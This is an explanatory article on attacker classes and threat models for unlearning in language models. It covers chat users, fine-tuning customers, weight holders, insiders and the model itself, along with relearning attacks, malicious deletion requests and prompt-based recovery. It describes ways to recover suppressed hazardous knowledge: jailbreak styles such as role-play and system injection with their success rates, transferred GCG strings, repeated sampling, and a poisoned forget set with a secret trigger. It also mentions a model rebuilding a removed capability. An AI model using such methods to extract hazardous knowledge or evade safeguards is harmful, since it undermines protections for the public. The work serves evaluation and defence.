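# Attacker classes in threat models for language model unlearning

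## What does an unlearning claim say, and why must it name an attacker?

Machine unlearning tries to remove chosen data or knowledge from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. The field's first purpose, erasing personal data, came from European privacy law. Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation, often called the "right to be forgotten", lets people demand that companies delete data about them. Many researchers take it to cover models trained on that data, though this is debated. Large language models added two more purposes, which are to remove copyrighted text, such as novels and news articles, and to remove hazardous knowledge that would help someone make a biological or chemical weapon or break into computer systems.

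A language model consists of billions of numbers called weights, or parameters. Training repeatedly adjusts these numbers so that the model gives a higher probability to the text in its training data. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of data. No single weight holds a single fact. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) stresses that nobody can find one training example in the weights and delete it, as they could with a record in a database.

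A developer can, however, train a new model without the offending data. If $D$ is the whole training data, $D_f$ the forget set (the data to remove) and $A$ the training procedure, then training only on the retain set, $D \setminus D_f$, yields the reference model, $A(D \setminus D_f)$. Because training involves chance, retraining can produce a range of models with different probabilities. Exact unlearning covers full retraining and any shortcut whose results follow the same probability distribution. One such shortcut, SISA, splits the training data into separate parts and trains a small model on each, so a deletion request requires retraining only the model whose part held the data. Liu (2024), in *Machine Unlearning in 2024*, sums up its appeal as "the algorithm is the proof". The drawback is that SISA produces a collection of small models where one large model would normally perform better.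 Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, judge the overhead prohibitive for large language models.

Approximate unlearning starts from the finished model and alters it until it resembles the reference model. In its strict form it comes with a mathematical bound. For any set $T$ of possible models,

$$\Pr[\text{unlearning gives a model in } T] \le e^{\epsilon}\,\Pr[\text{retraining gives a model in } T] + \delta,$$

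where small values of $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ mean a close match. Bogen and colleagues note that nearly all methods with such proofs come from older work on models that sort inputs into fixed classes, and do not carry over directly to models that write text. On language models, developers mostly do what Liu calls empirical unlearning: they fine-tune in a direction that ought to weaken the unwanted knowledge, then test whether it worked. With no proof to lean on, the whole weight of the claim rests on the test.

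### Three methods and two benchmarks

Gradient ascent is the most direct method. Ordinary training lowers a quantity called the loss, which is large when the model gives low probability to the right text. Gradient ascent raises the loss on the forget set, in the hope of running the original training backwards. If $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to answer $y$ after prompt $x$, the method minimises

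$$L_{\text{GA}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_f}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y|x)\right].$$

The logarithm has no lower limit, so the method keeps lowering the answer's probability long after the answer has become improbable. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reports that this quickly reduced the model's general usefulness to zero and turned its answers to gibberish, which the paper calls catastrophic collapse. Developers often add ordinary training on the retain set to preserve the model's other abilities.

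Negative preference optimisation (NPO), which Zhang and colleagues proposed as a remedy, makes the push fade as it succeeds. It compares the current probability of the unwanted answer with the probability under the original model. Call this ratio $r$. The loss is

$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_f}\left[\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right)\right],$$

with $\beta$ a positive constant. Taking the gradient gives the gradient-ascent step multiplied by $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$. At the start $r = 1$ and the factor is 1, so the two methods begin identically. With $\beta = 1$, once the answer has become a hundred times less likely than before, the factor has fallen to about one fiftieth. Zhang and colleagues proved that the drift toward collapse is exponentially slower than under gradient ascent. (They call the original model the "reference model" and the one that never saw the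 forget set the "retrained model", so readers who move between papers need to watch the terms.)

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) changes a model's activations, the numbers that each layer produces and later layers use to predict the next word. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) picked one layer and a fixed random direction, then fine-tuned the model so that hazardous text produces large activations along that direction. Later layers then have trouble using these activations. A second term in the loss keeps activations on harmless text close to those of the original model. The researchers used biology papers and GitHub documents about hacking as the hazardous text, and Wikipedia as the harmless text.

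The same paper introduced WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of four-option multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. The published abstract of *The WMDP Benchmark* gives 3,668 questions, and another version of the paper gives 4,157. Experts wrote the questions as a proxy for dangerous knowledge, covering its precursors, neighbours and components and leaving out the most sensitive material. Random guessing scores 25%. On Zephyr-7B, a small open model, RMU cut accuracy on the biology questions from 63.7% to 31.2% and on the cybersecurity questions from 44.0% to 28.2%, while the score on a broad test of general knowledge fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. That average hides some damage to related subjects, as Li and colleagues found that the model had also lost knowledge of introductory virology.

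*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) tests unlearning on invented facts that no model could have learned elsewhere. GPT-4 made up 200 authors and wrote 20 questions and answers about each. A model is fine-tuned on all 200 and then has to forget 2, 10 or 20 of them. Because the facts enter only in a short round of fine-tuning, building the reference model takes little compute, and Maini and colleagues could compare the unlearned model with it directly. Their measure, the truth ratio, divides the average probability of several wrong answers by the probability of a paraphrase of the right one. A low ratio shows that a model still favors the right answer, even if it no longer recites the sentence it learned. None of the methods in the original paper passed this test. Zhang and colleagues later reported reasonable results with NPO even for forgetting half of the invented authors, whereas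 earlier methods struggled with a tenth.

WMDP has no equivalent of TOFU's reference model, because retraining a large model from scratch without the biology data is too expensive. It uses chance accuracy as the target instead. This is a weaker standard, because it measures performance on only one kind of question and doesn't show how a model that was never trained on the hazardous papers would behave.

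### Suppression and removal

A model may still contain knowledge that it fails to show on a test. In 2023 Eldan and Russinovich tried to make a model forget the *Harry Potter* books by fine-tuning it on alternative continuations of the text, and reported success on some 300 questions about the series. Lynch and colleagues then gave the model multiple-choice questions about the same books, and it answered accurately. Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, use the case to warn that changing the question format can reveal knowledge that a benchmark had counted as gone.

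Suppression means that the knowledge stays in the weights but no longer shows in ordinary outputs. Removal means that the weights no longer hold it, so no attack can recover it. Shankar and colleagues place a third level between the two, at which the model's internal traces of the knowledge are weaker but partial recovery remains possible.

A method's intended goal is a poor guide to which of these it achieves. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025) classes gradient ascent and NPO as attempts at removal and RMU as an attempt at suppression, but cites recent findings that many of the supposed removal methods behave much like suppression. This can happen with NPO because probabilities must add up to one. When the exact wording of an answer becomes less likely, other outputs become more likely, and Shankar and colleagues describe how these can include paraphrases of the same fact. They found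 no method in the families they reviewed that achieves equivalence to retraining.

Even retraining may leave a model able to produce what it was meant to forget, which limits what anyone can reasonably promise. In an example from Bogen and colleagues, a developer could remove every copyrighted picture of Spiderman from the training data, and the new model might still draw something that resembles him, because models generalise from the remaining data. Removing data therefore achieves less than removing knowledge, and a broad target such as "how to synthesize a toxic molecule" does not correspond to any list of documents to leave out.

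### Who is asking?

Thaker and colleagues put a filter on a model that had learned the TOFU authors, without unlearning anything. The filter searched each question and answer for the name of an author on the forget list and replaced the reply with a refusal if it found one. It blocked every forget-set question for the two smaller forget sets and 99.7% for the largest, and it did not affect answers to retain-set questions. Measured only by what the model answers, that is close to perfect. But the weights had not changed, so anyone with a copy of the model could run it without the filter and get the answers. Even a chat user might get past the filter with a question that avoided the full name.

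The claim that a model has "forgotten" a set of authors can't be judged true or false until it specifies who is trying to recover the information, and how. The same applies to RMU. Li and colleagues' main result is that an attacker who sends standard multiple-choice questions, and sees only the model's output and the scores it gives to possible next words, gets answers little better than guesses. They also trained simple classifiers on the model's activations, and these did little better than chance. But Shankar and colleagues describe later work in which attackers with full access to an unlearned model restored its WMDP biology score to its old level. Both results can be correct because the attackers had different levels of access.

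An unlearning claim, in the full sense, is a statement that a given class of attacker can no longer get given knowledge out of a model. It therefore needs what security researchers call a threat model, a description of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Thaker and colleagues observed, without giving a count, that most unlearning papers state no threat model. They did count how papers test unlearning. Of the 72 papers from 2024 in a public, volunteer-curated list of unlearning research, 82% used a forget set of questions the model should now fail and a retain set it should still answer. TOFU and WMDP alone appeared in 31% of the papers. Testing this way implicitly assumes an attacker who asks only the benchmark's questions, in the benchmark's format.

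The list dates from September 2024, and some later papers are more explicit about the attacker. *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (2025) considers only people who ask a closed model simple questions in varied formats, and unlearning methods had trouble even with them. *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025) defines two attackers. One sees only the text that a hosted model returns. The other downloads the unlearned weights, has no earlier version of the model, and may retrain the unlearned model for at most 150 steps on at most 400 samples of forget-set data. A reader can dispute those limits, whereas a bare claim of forgetting gives no limits to dispute. Labels still need care, because two attackers who reach a model only through the provider's service can see different things. The first attacker in *Dual-Space Smoothness* sees only text, while the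 "API-access" attacker of Li and colleagues also sees the model's scores for possible next words. As late as July 2026, Shankar and colleagues wrote that most published evaluations assume an attacker who can only send prompts, though they cited an earlier paper for this and made no new count.

Leaving the attacker unnamed also leads to disagreement about when suppression is enough. Ren and colleagues suggest that it may be enough for filtering harmful knowledge. Shankar and colleagues hold that hazardous knowledge calls for true removal, but they have in mind attackers who may have the weights.

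Five classes of attacker cover the situations that matter for language models, each with its own access to the model:

- Chat users send prompts to a hosted model and see only what the service returns.
- Fine-tuning customers can also have the provider train the hosted model on data of their choosing, but never receive the weights.
- Weight holders have their own copy of the parameters, whether through an open release, a leak or a theft, and can inspect, alter and retrain it as they please.
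- Insiders work for the developer or have comparable access, which may include the training data and versions of the model from before the unlearning.
- The unlearned model itself makes up the last class, since Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, warn that a model may rebuild a lost capability by recombining the harmless knowledge it kept.

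## What distinguishes one class of attacker from another?

Thaker and colleagues recommend that unlearning papers make attackers comparable by describing them along four dimensions: the questions the attacker asks, the attacker's access to the weights, what the service returns, and the attacker's access to earlier versions of the model. They offer these as a starting point, not a complete list.

### Access, knowledge and data

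The query distribution is the range of inputs an attacker sends. A benign user asks ordinary questions like those in the benchmark. An "honest-but-curious" attacker also asks natural questions, but picks the ones most likely to expose the knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove. Other attackers send anything, including strings of characters that no person would write. Thaker and colleagues assumed only the benign user in their experiments, since testing against stronger attackers makes sense once a method has passed the test with benign users.

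Attackers differ in whether they can download the model's weights or must reach the model through an API, the interface that lets outside programs use a hosted model. Thaker and colleagues group weight access and further training together. The two often go together, but fine-tuning customers can have a model trained without receiving its weights, so they form a separate class.

An attacker using an API may see only the text of the reply, or also the model's score for every possible next word. The API may limit the number of questions, and it may give the same reply each time or vary it at random. If unlearning has moved the right answer from first place to second, a fixed reply no longer contains it, but an attacker who sees the scores can still find it. An attacker who can repeatedly question a model that varies its replies will probably get the answer too.

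Finally, attackers differ in when they had access to the model. Someone who kept a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from before the unlearning can compare it with the new version. Thaker and colleagues call this a differencing attack, and it is also known as a two-model attack.

A paper may define its attacker narrowly, but some limits are more believable than others. Thaker and colleagues point out that a provider can more realistically restrict access to its weights than restrict what people ask. They also expect a trade-off, in which a method that withstands arbitrary input strings may reasonably reduce the model's general usefulness more than a method built for honest-but-curious users. Comparing the two methods without considering their threat models is therefore unfair.

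The four dimensions leave out what the attacker knows and what data they hold. Vassilev (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, puts knowledge and capabilities under separate headings. Someone who knows which unlearning method a provider used can target its weak points, but can't change the weights with that knowledge alone. *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* assumes that attackers know the model's general architecture, because they can usually find it online.

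The attacker's data matters most in relearning attacks, which restore unlearned knowledge through further training. Papers differ in the training data they allow. *Dual-Space Smoothness* gives the attacker a small part of the forget set. *BLADE* (2026), which tests its proposed unlearning method on TOFU, lets the attacker train on the original forget data. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) uses unrelated real-world facts or 400 question-answer pairs from the retain set in its main tests, and includes parts of the forget set only in a harder, additional test.

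Relearning with unrelated facts is a different attack from relearning with forget-set data. Unrelated facts do not contain the missing answers, so any that return must come from what the weights still store. In *Unlearning That Lasts*, training on harmless data of this kind brought one NPO-based method, designed to resist such relearning, back up to 58% accuracy on the forget set. Forget-set data contains the answers, so training on it could teach them even to a model that had never seen them.

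### Which attacks count against a class

An attack can refute a claim about a class of attacker only if it is admissible, meaning that members of that class have everything the attack needs. This includes the required access to the model, the values it returns, the data, any older checkpoints and the computing power. A relearning attack on downloaded weights therefore does not refute a claim about chat users. A developer also cannot leave out an admissible attack just because it is inconvenient, so a claim about chat users has to hold against every prompt they can type, including one they copied from a website.

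Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) is an automated search for a string of odd-looking characters that, when added to a question, makes a model answer it. The search requires the model's weights, because it uses gradients to show how each change to the string would affect the output. *BLADE* and Shankar and colleagues nevertheless list GCG as a black-box attack, meaning one that needs only questions and replies. Chat users cannot run the search on a hosted model, but they can run it on an open model and paste the resulting string into the hosted one, hoping it works there too. GCG is therefore admissible for chat users only when the search is run on an open model, and a paper that reports a GCG test needs to say which model it used for the search.

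A threat model also needs to limit the attacker's computing power. *Dual-Space Smoothness* ran its attacks on a single graphics card, as an estimate of what a realistic user of such services could afford. A state agency that had stolen the weights would not be limited to one card.

The table applies the rule to the five classes. "Jailbreak prompts" are prompts written to get around a model's training to refuse.

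| Class | Access | Admissible attack families | What the defender still controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat users | Prompts to a hosted model and its replies, sometimes with scores for possible next words | Rephrased questions, jailbreak prompts, long conversations, character strings prepared on another model | The weights, filters on questions and replies, what the service returns, query limits, user accounts |
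| Fine-tuning customers | The same, plus training of the hosted model on their own data | The same, plus relearning through the provider's service | The same, plus which training data and settings to accept, and checks on the model after training |
| Weight holders | A copy of the unlearned model's parameters | Any prompt without filters, gradient-guided prompt search, relearning without supervision, changes to weights or activations, compression to lower precision | Only what the developer did to the weights before they got out, and whether the data and earlier checkpoints stay private |
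| Insiders | Depends on the job, and may include the forget set, training data, earlier checkpoints and unlearning code | Two-model attacks, relearning on the original forget set, tampering with the unlearning; with a copy of the weights, also everything open to a weight holder | Who may see or copy what, logs and approvals, whether old checkpoints and data still exist |
| The unlearned model itself | The knowledge it kept, plus the documents, tools and computing time its deployment supplies | Working out the missing knowledge from what remains | Tools and documents, limits on reasoning, monitoring of outputs, what else to unlearn |

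### Measuring what an attack recovers

When a relearning attack raises a model's score on the forget set, part of the rise may come from suppressed knowledge and part from the attacker's own training data. Excess recovery separates the two by running the attack on two models. Let $M_u$ be the unlearned model, $M_{\text{ref}}$ the reference model that never saw the forget set, and $S(a, M)$ the forget-set score that attack $a$ achieves on model $M$. Then

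$$E(a) = S(a, M_u) - S(a, M_{\text{ref}}).$$

The attack has to follow the same procedure on the unlearned model and the reference model, with the same data and budget. For a prompt search, this means repeating the search on the reference model, because a string fitted to one model may not work on another.

Suppose a model scores 65% on a four-option test before unlearning and 28% afterwards, where guessing scores 25%. An attacker then trains the unlearned model on a few hundred biology questions, which raises its score to 55%, a raw gain of 27 points. The same training raises the reference model's score from 28% to 40%. Excess recovery is therefore 55 − 40 = 15 percentage points. The other 12 points of the raw gain are what the training would have taught a model with nothing to recover.

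Guessing also makes gaps in test scores smaller than the gaps in knowledge behind them. A model that knows a share $k$ of the answers and guesses the rest at random scores $k + (1-k)/4$ on average. For such a model, a score of 55% corresponds to knowing 40% of the answers and a score of 40% to knowing 20%, so a 15-point gap in scores reflects a 20-point gap in known answers.

In a second invented example, very aggressive unlearning has severely damaged a model, which scores 25% before the attack and 26% after it. Its excess recovery is 26 − 40 = −14 points, so it failed to learn even what an intact model learned from the same data. The raw gain of one point would make this damage look like excellent resistance.

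*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports the raw gain after relearning for 11 unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, on the biology and cybersecurity questions of WMDP. The version unlearned with RMU regained about 27 points, and a variant called Adaptive-RMU regained about 30. Some other versions regained little only because their general behaviour had already collapsed. Raw gains are also hard to compare between models that start from different scores. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) addresses this by saving versions throughout unlearning and comparing pairs that had nearly the same forget-set accuracy before the attack.

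Neither fix replaces a reference model. *UNO* (2025), a paper on image generators, used one: a model retrained without the forgotten class of images. It applied the same short round of relearning to this model and to unlearned models, then compared how often each produced the class again. It divides one change by the other, whereas excess recovery subtracts scores. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, every unlearned model regained more than the retrained one. Results differed on other datasets, and each figure comes from a single attack run, so the method of comparison is more useful here than the numbers.

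Where no reference model exists, as with WMDP, researchers usually have to rely on raw gains or chance accuracy. Excess recovery also measures how much knowledge unlearning left behind, not how dangerous the attacked model is. If an attack brings both the unlearned model and the reference model to 60% accuracy, excess recovery is zero, but the attacker still has a model that answers many of the questions. A claim about hazardous knowledge therefore needs both the score after the attack and the excess recovery.

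### Why the classes do not form one ladder

Write $\mathcal{A}_C$ for all the attacks admissible for class $C$. A claim about that class has to withstand the best of them, so the relevant quantity is

$$E^*_C = \max_{a \in \mathcal{A}_C} E(a).$$

If members of another class $D$ can do everything that members of $C$ can do, then every attack in $\mathcal{A}_C$ is also in $\mathcal{A}_D$. Members of $D$ can therefore use the best attack available to $C$, so $E^*_D \ge E^*_C$.

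Three of the classes can be ranked by what they are able to do. Fine-tuning customers can send any prompt that chat users can. Weight holders can send the same prompts without the provider's filters and, with enough computing power, can run any training that a provider would run for a customer. *BLADE* accordingly calls relearning on the forget data a "strictly stronger threat model" than prompting, and its own method resisted prompt attacks better than it resisted relearning. However, this ranking applies to the best possible attack from each class, and researchers can only measure the attacks they try. *REBEL* (2026) found that relearning results do not reliably rank methods by how much an adaptive prompter can extract.

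Insiders' access depends on their jobs, so they can't all be ranked above attackers who hold only the unlearned weights. An engineer may have the pre-unlearning checkpoint and the original forget set, neither of which comes with a public release of the unlearned weights. A contractor who assembled the forget set knows exactly what the developer tried to remove, but may not have permission to copy any weights, and would then be able to do less with the model than a stranger who downloaded it. A claim about insiders is therefore useful only if it is clear which jobs it covers.

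The unlearned model fits the ladder even less well. Weight holders can run their own copy and let it reason for as long as they like. But a deployed model may receive a company's internal documents, search results or the outputs of specialised tools, none of which come with the weights. A model in ordinary use, however, cannot retrain itself or compare itself with an earlier checkpoint unless someone gives it the means. Its access overlaps with the weight holder's but doesn't include all of it, so a test against one can't replace a test against the other.

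### What "black-box", "grey-box" and "white-box" hide

Security papers usually describe attackers as white-box, black-box or grey-box, which slides by Vassilev list under attacker knowledge. In the usual definitions, a white-box attacker sees the whole system, a black-box attacker sees only inputs and outputs, and a grey-box attacker is somewhere in between. Papers on unlearning use these labels so inconsistently that relearning appears under all three.

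Papers differ on how to classify relearning, in which an attacker trains an unlearned model further. Shankar and colleagues' survey of July 2026 classifies it as grey-box, while *Dual-Space Smoothness* classifies it as white-box. According to *FIT to Forget* (2026), which studies models that receive one deletion request after another, relearning attacks often assume a black-box setting.

In the survey by Shankar and colleagues, a grey-box attacker knows the model's architecture or family, or knows that a particular unlearning procedure was used. This knowledge alone doesn't let the attacker train the model. Training requires a fine-tuning service or the weights, and the grey-box label doesn't specify which the attacker has. The category also includes soft-prompt attacks, in which the attacker adjusts the numbers that represent the input instead of choosing words, but a typical chat service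 accepts only words. Shankar and colleagues also call grey-box conditions the most relevant for open-source deployments, but anyone who downloads an open model has its full weights and is therefore a white-box attacker by the survey's definition.

*Dual-Space Smoothness* is clearer about access, but its "white-box" attacker lacks the full training data, the retain set and any earlier checkpoint. A reader who sees only the label could easily assume that the method was tested against an insider with both the original and unlearned models. The paper cites Thaker and colleagues and lists three dimensions of its threat model, omitting time, although it excludes earlier checkpoints a few sentences later.

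Papers also define "white-box" differently. *Threats, Attacks, and Defenses in Machine Unlearning* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) reserves the term for an attacker who knows the architecture, the parameters, the training and unlearning algorithms, and the data. By that definition, the attacker that *Dual-Space Smoothness* calls white-box is grey-box. *Forgetting to Forget* (2025) uses "white-box" for an attacker with access to the unlearning process, including its data and objectives, which many people who have the model's weights lack.

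The meaning of "black-box" also varies between papers. In *Dual-Space Smoothness*, a black-box attacker sees only the text of replies. *Unlearn and Burn* (2024), which deals with hostile deletion requests, gives its black-box attacker the model's loss on any chosen example and assumes that the attacker knows the unlearning algorithm. Liu, Ye and colleagues say a black-box attacker cannot modify the training process, which would exclude relearning, though *FIT to Forget* classes it as a black-box attack.

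The terms "black-box", "grey-box" and "white-box" rank attackers roughly by how much they know about a system, but recovery depends mainly on what they can do to it. A black-box attacker may or may not have a provider that sells fine-tuning, a grey-box attacker may have access to any part of the system, and a white-box attacker may or may not have the earlier checkpoint. The names of the five classes avoid some of this confusion, but a claim still has to include the data, the budget and the returned values.

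### People who request deletion in order to cause harm

A service that unlearns on request gives outsiders another way to affect the model. Liu, Ye and colleagues distinguish between people who contribute training data, people who request unlearning and people who use the model, and note that one person can play several of these roles. Someone who requests unlearning may be trying to damage the model for everyone else.

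The crudest approach is to request the deletion of data the model was not trained on. *A Duty to Forget, a Right to be Assured?* (2023) describes users who alter their examples before submitting them for deletion. A user might add features of a second class to 100 images of one class, then ask a service to unlearn them, so that the model also gets worse at recognizing the second class. The attacker in *Unlearn and Burn* submits constructed examples that were never in the training data. A provider can defend itself by checking whether the submitted data matches what it trained on, for instance by comparing digital fingerprints of the files.

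This check fails against someone who supplied the data, because the examples they ask to have deleted really were in the training set. *Releasing Malevolence from Benevolence* (2024) describes a "contribute and then revoke" plan, in which a user contributes harmless data chosen so that its later removal will ruin the model, then invokes the right to be forgotten. Liu, Ye and colleagues describe a related attack, in which the attacker contributes poisoned examples together with others that cancel their effect, then asks for the second group to be deleted. The provider has to look at the effect of the deletion instead, and may refuse a request if the model's performance on clean data and on the data in question differs too much.

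Much of this work concerned image classifiers, but language models have similar weaknesses. *FIT to Forget* considers a burst of requests that makes a model collapse. *Towards Unveiling Vulnerabilities of Large Reasoning Models in Machine Unlearning* (2026) designs requests to corrupt both a model's written reasoning and its final answer. *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) reviews attacks that tie unlearning to common, harmless words, so that the model performs worse whenever they appear. It suggests that users name only what they want removed and that the provider build the forget set. Requests made without bad intent can also cause damage. *Confess What You Know* (2026) finds that a forget set containing things the model barely knew can harm the knowledge it was supposed to keep.

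Requiring requesters to name the target instead of supplying data does not fully prevent attacks. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied requests that were legitimate in every respect. A model's internal representations of two unrelated things can overlap, so unlearning one can damage the other. The attacker searches a large knowledge database for removable entries whose representations overlap with a target's, then requests their deletion without mentioning the target. Another language model graded answers from 0 to 1. After gradient ascent on such a request, Llama-3.1-8B's score on a set of demographic groups fell from 0.850 to 0.281. Averaged over all settings, scores fell by 0.331 for the targets and 0.082 for unrelated entries. Random requests of the same size lowered the targets' scores by only 0.052. An attacker without the weights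 could choose the entries using a smaller model from the same family and still do damage, though less.

People who make malicious unlearning requests want to remove more knowledge from the model, whereas recovery attackers want to restore some of what was removed. A malicious request can therefore succeed even when the unlearning claim is entirely true. Excess recovery on the requested entries would be zero, and the harm would show up only in tests of knowledge that nobody asked to remove. The defences differ too, since a provider has to vet requests and check for side effects, and resistance to relearning would not help. *Forgetting to Forget* describes an exception in which someone who controls the unlearning process poisons the forget set, so that the model appears to forget but reveals the knowledge when a secret trigger appears in the prompt. That is a recovery attack, and it belongs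 in the insider class.

The two problems also overlap when a provider tries to repair the damage, because the repair can restore some of the knowledge that a relearning attacker wants to recover. Li, Zhu and colleagues propose a defence that retrains the model on the damaged targets while trying to keep the requested entries suppressed. On general facts, after gradient ascent on Llama-3.1-8B, the defence raised the score on the targets from 0.498 to 0.800, close to the original 0.842. But the score on the requested entries, which the provider had agreed to remove, also rose from 0.377 to 0.590, compared with 0.830 before unlearning.

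## What can a chat user recover with prompts alone?

A chat user who sees only the text of each reply can reword a question, ask it a hundred times, hold a long conversation with the model, or have a second language model write the prompts. But an unlearned model can also fail without being attacked.

### Ordinary questions

Each question in TOFU concerns one fictional author, who belongs to either the forget set or the retain set. Thaker and colleagues combined two such questions in one prompt, one about a forgotten author and one about a retained author. A model retrained without the forgotten author made up an answer to the first question and answered the second correctly. The unlearned models did not handle the two questions separately. One, trained by preference optimisation to favour refusals over the forgotten answers, refused the whole prompt. Another used ECO, which uses a classifier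 to flag forget-set prompts and then corrupts them. The classifier did not flag the combined prompt, and the model answered both questions correctly.

Only the ECO reply reveals forgotten information, and it is a single example. The experiment scored only the answers about retained authors. Preference optimisation and ECO both did much worse on these when the prompt also mentioned a forgotten author, mostly because they refused everything. Gradient ascent's score stayed steady, though it started lower. The paired test therefore measures damage to retained knowledge, but not how often models reveal forgotten facts.

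Thaker and colleagues also altered harmless multiple-choice questions of the kind that accompany WMDP. They replaced one wrong option with "SARS-CoV-2", a term that appears often in the biology papers RMU trains on, and left the right option in place. The original Zephyr-7B generally did better on the altered questions. After RMU, the same change lowered the model's accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, by 28%, to nearly the level of guessing. The test doesn't recover forgotten facts or show whether RMU hides hazardous knowledge, but it counts against the claim that RMU leaves other knowledge intact.

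A user can recover facts by changing the form of a question. *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* asked for the same facts about 200 real people in several formats and measured the probability a model assigned to the right answer. Training Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse such questions cut that probability by 58% for plain questions, 34% for fill-in-the-blank sentences and less than 6% for multiple choice. The right multiple-choice option still had an average probability of 67%, so a user would usually get the right answer in that format.

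The likely reason is that unlearning lowers the probability of particular tokens, the words and word fragments a model writes with. Training may suppress "1947" as an author's year of birth without suppressing the letter "A" that stands for 1947 in a multiple-choice question. Spelling an answer out character by character has a similar effect because the model then uses different tokens. Gradient ascent cut the probability of the right answer by 42% for plain questions but by only 15% for spelled-out ones.

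Large drops can also be misleading. On another model, Mistral-7B, NPO cut spelled-out answers about the forgotten people by 80%, but also cut those about retained people by 72%, so most of the apparent forgetting was general damage. The paper's own method makes the model treat one person as another, such as Stephen King as Donald Trump. On Llama-3, it worked better than the older methods in every format but still left the right multiple-choice option at 54%.

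### Conversations and repeated attempts

Pan and Wang (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, asked unlearned models the WMDP biology questions and then challenged their answers. In the mildest version, they asked the model to reconsider without hinting whether it had been right. The accuracy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct unlearned with NPO rose from 24.9%, about chance, to 47.8%. The model changed 26% of its answers, and at least seven in eight of those changes must have been from wrong to right to raise its score by almost 23 points. A model that was only guessing would gain nothing, on average, by switching. The effect was much weaker on Zephyr-7B, where the plain NPO version's score hardly changed, although a version with added training on retain data rose from 25.5% to 36.6%.

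When Pan and Wang told the Llama model it was wrong each time it made a mistake, its score reached 69.7%. That score overstates what an attacker can do, because only someone with the answer key knows when to object. Ruling out one wrong option also raises the expected score from pure guessing from 25% to 50%, since a guesser who misses the first time has a one-in-three chance on the second try.

Unlearning with NPO cut Llama's MMLU score from 57.4% to 27.7%, so it had badly damaged the model's answers to multiple-choice questions on almost any subject. Asking the model to reconsider may have restored its ability to answer such questions in general, including those about biology. The knowledge was still there, but few developers would have released a model this damaged.

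RMU was more resistant, staying at about 27% on Llama when the model reconsidered its answers. Pan and Wang then put the test question at the end of a conversation in which a simulated user asked other questions and corrected the model's mistakes. After a conversation about WMDP biology, the RMU model's MMLU score fell from 55.2% to 23.0%, which is below chance. After one about sociology, it rose to about 61%. So RMU withstands conversation partly because the model stops working once the forbidden subject comes up, much as it did when "SARS-CoV-2" appeared among the options. For the models unlearned with gradient ascent or NPO, earlier conversation raised the biology score by at most about ten points. Some of this gain came from conversations about sociology, which cannot have supplied the answers.

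A user can also send the same question many times. Most tests of unlearning use greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token and so gives the same reply each time. Chat services usually sample, which means that they pick tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities. *Leak@$k$* (2025) objects that even earlier tests with sampling measured the leakage of each reply and took the average, which hides what a persistent user can get. If one reply reveals the answer with probability $p$, and the replies are independent, then

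$$\Pr[\text{at least one leak in } k \text{ replies}] = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

If $p$ is 1%, a greedy test would normally find no leak and an average would show 1%, but a user who asked 100 times would have a 63% chance of seeing the answer at least once. After 300 attempts, the chance is 95%.

The user then has to pick the right reply from many wrong ones. That is easy for a phone number, which anyone can check by dialling it, and much harder for a step in a laboratory procedure. A reference model would also produce some correct answers by chance, especially when there are few possible answers. One possible defence is to make the model's replies less random, which an earlier method did by adding a term to NPO. *Leak@$k$* argues instead that a good unlearning method should keep replies varied and still never produce the sensitive tokens.

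### Prompts written by a second model

The most determined chat users can automate the search. Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, on all 200 TOFU authors, then made it forget two of them, who account for 40 questions. They compared four unlearning methods: NPO, its simplified version SimNPO, RMU, and AltPO, which also trains the model to give plausible alternative answers.

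A second model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, wrote prompts in eight styles and rewrote the ones that failed, following the REBEL attack. A third model, fine-tuned on TOFU, scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how much of the right answer it contained. Any score above 0.2 counted as a success. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Style | What the prompt does | NPO | SimNPO | AltPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
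| Role-play | Gives the model a character to answer as | 75.0 | 80.0 | 77.5 | 87.5 |
| Authority | Presents the question as serious research | 82.5 | 82.5 | 90.0 | 87.5 |
| System injection | Imitates an instruction from the operator | 87.5 | 85.0 | 90.0 | 87.5 |
| Direct | Asks for the full factual answer | 77.5 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 82.5 |
| Hypothetical | Asks what someone would answer in an imagined world | 80.0 | 77.5 | 85.0 | 82.5 |
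| Multiple choice | Asks about possible answers | 47.5 | 50.0 | 45.0 | 70.0 |
| Structured reasoning | Asks for an organised, reasoned reply | 60.0 | 65.0 | 60.0 | 82.5 |
| Completion | Starts a text for the model to finish | 72.5 | 77.5 | 75.0 | 95.0 |
| All eight styles | Mean of the rates above | 72.8 | 74.7 | 75.3 | 84.3 |

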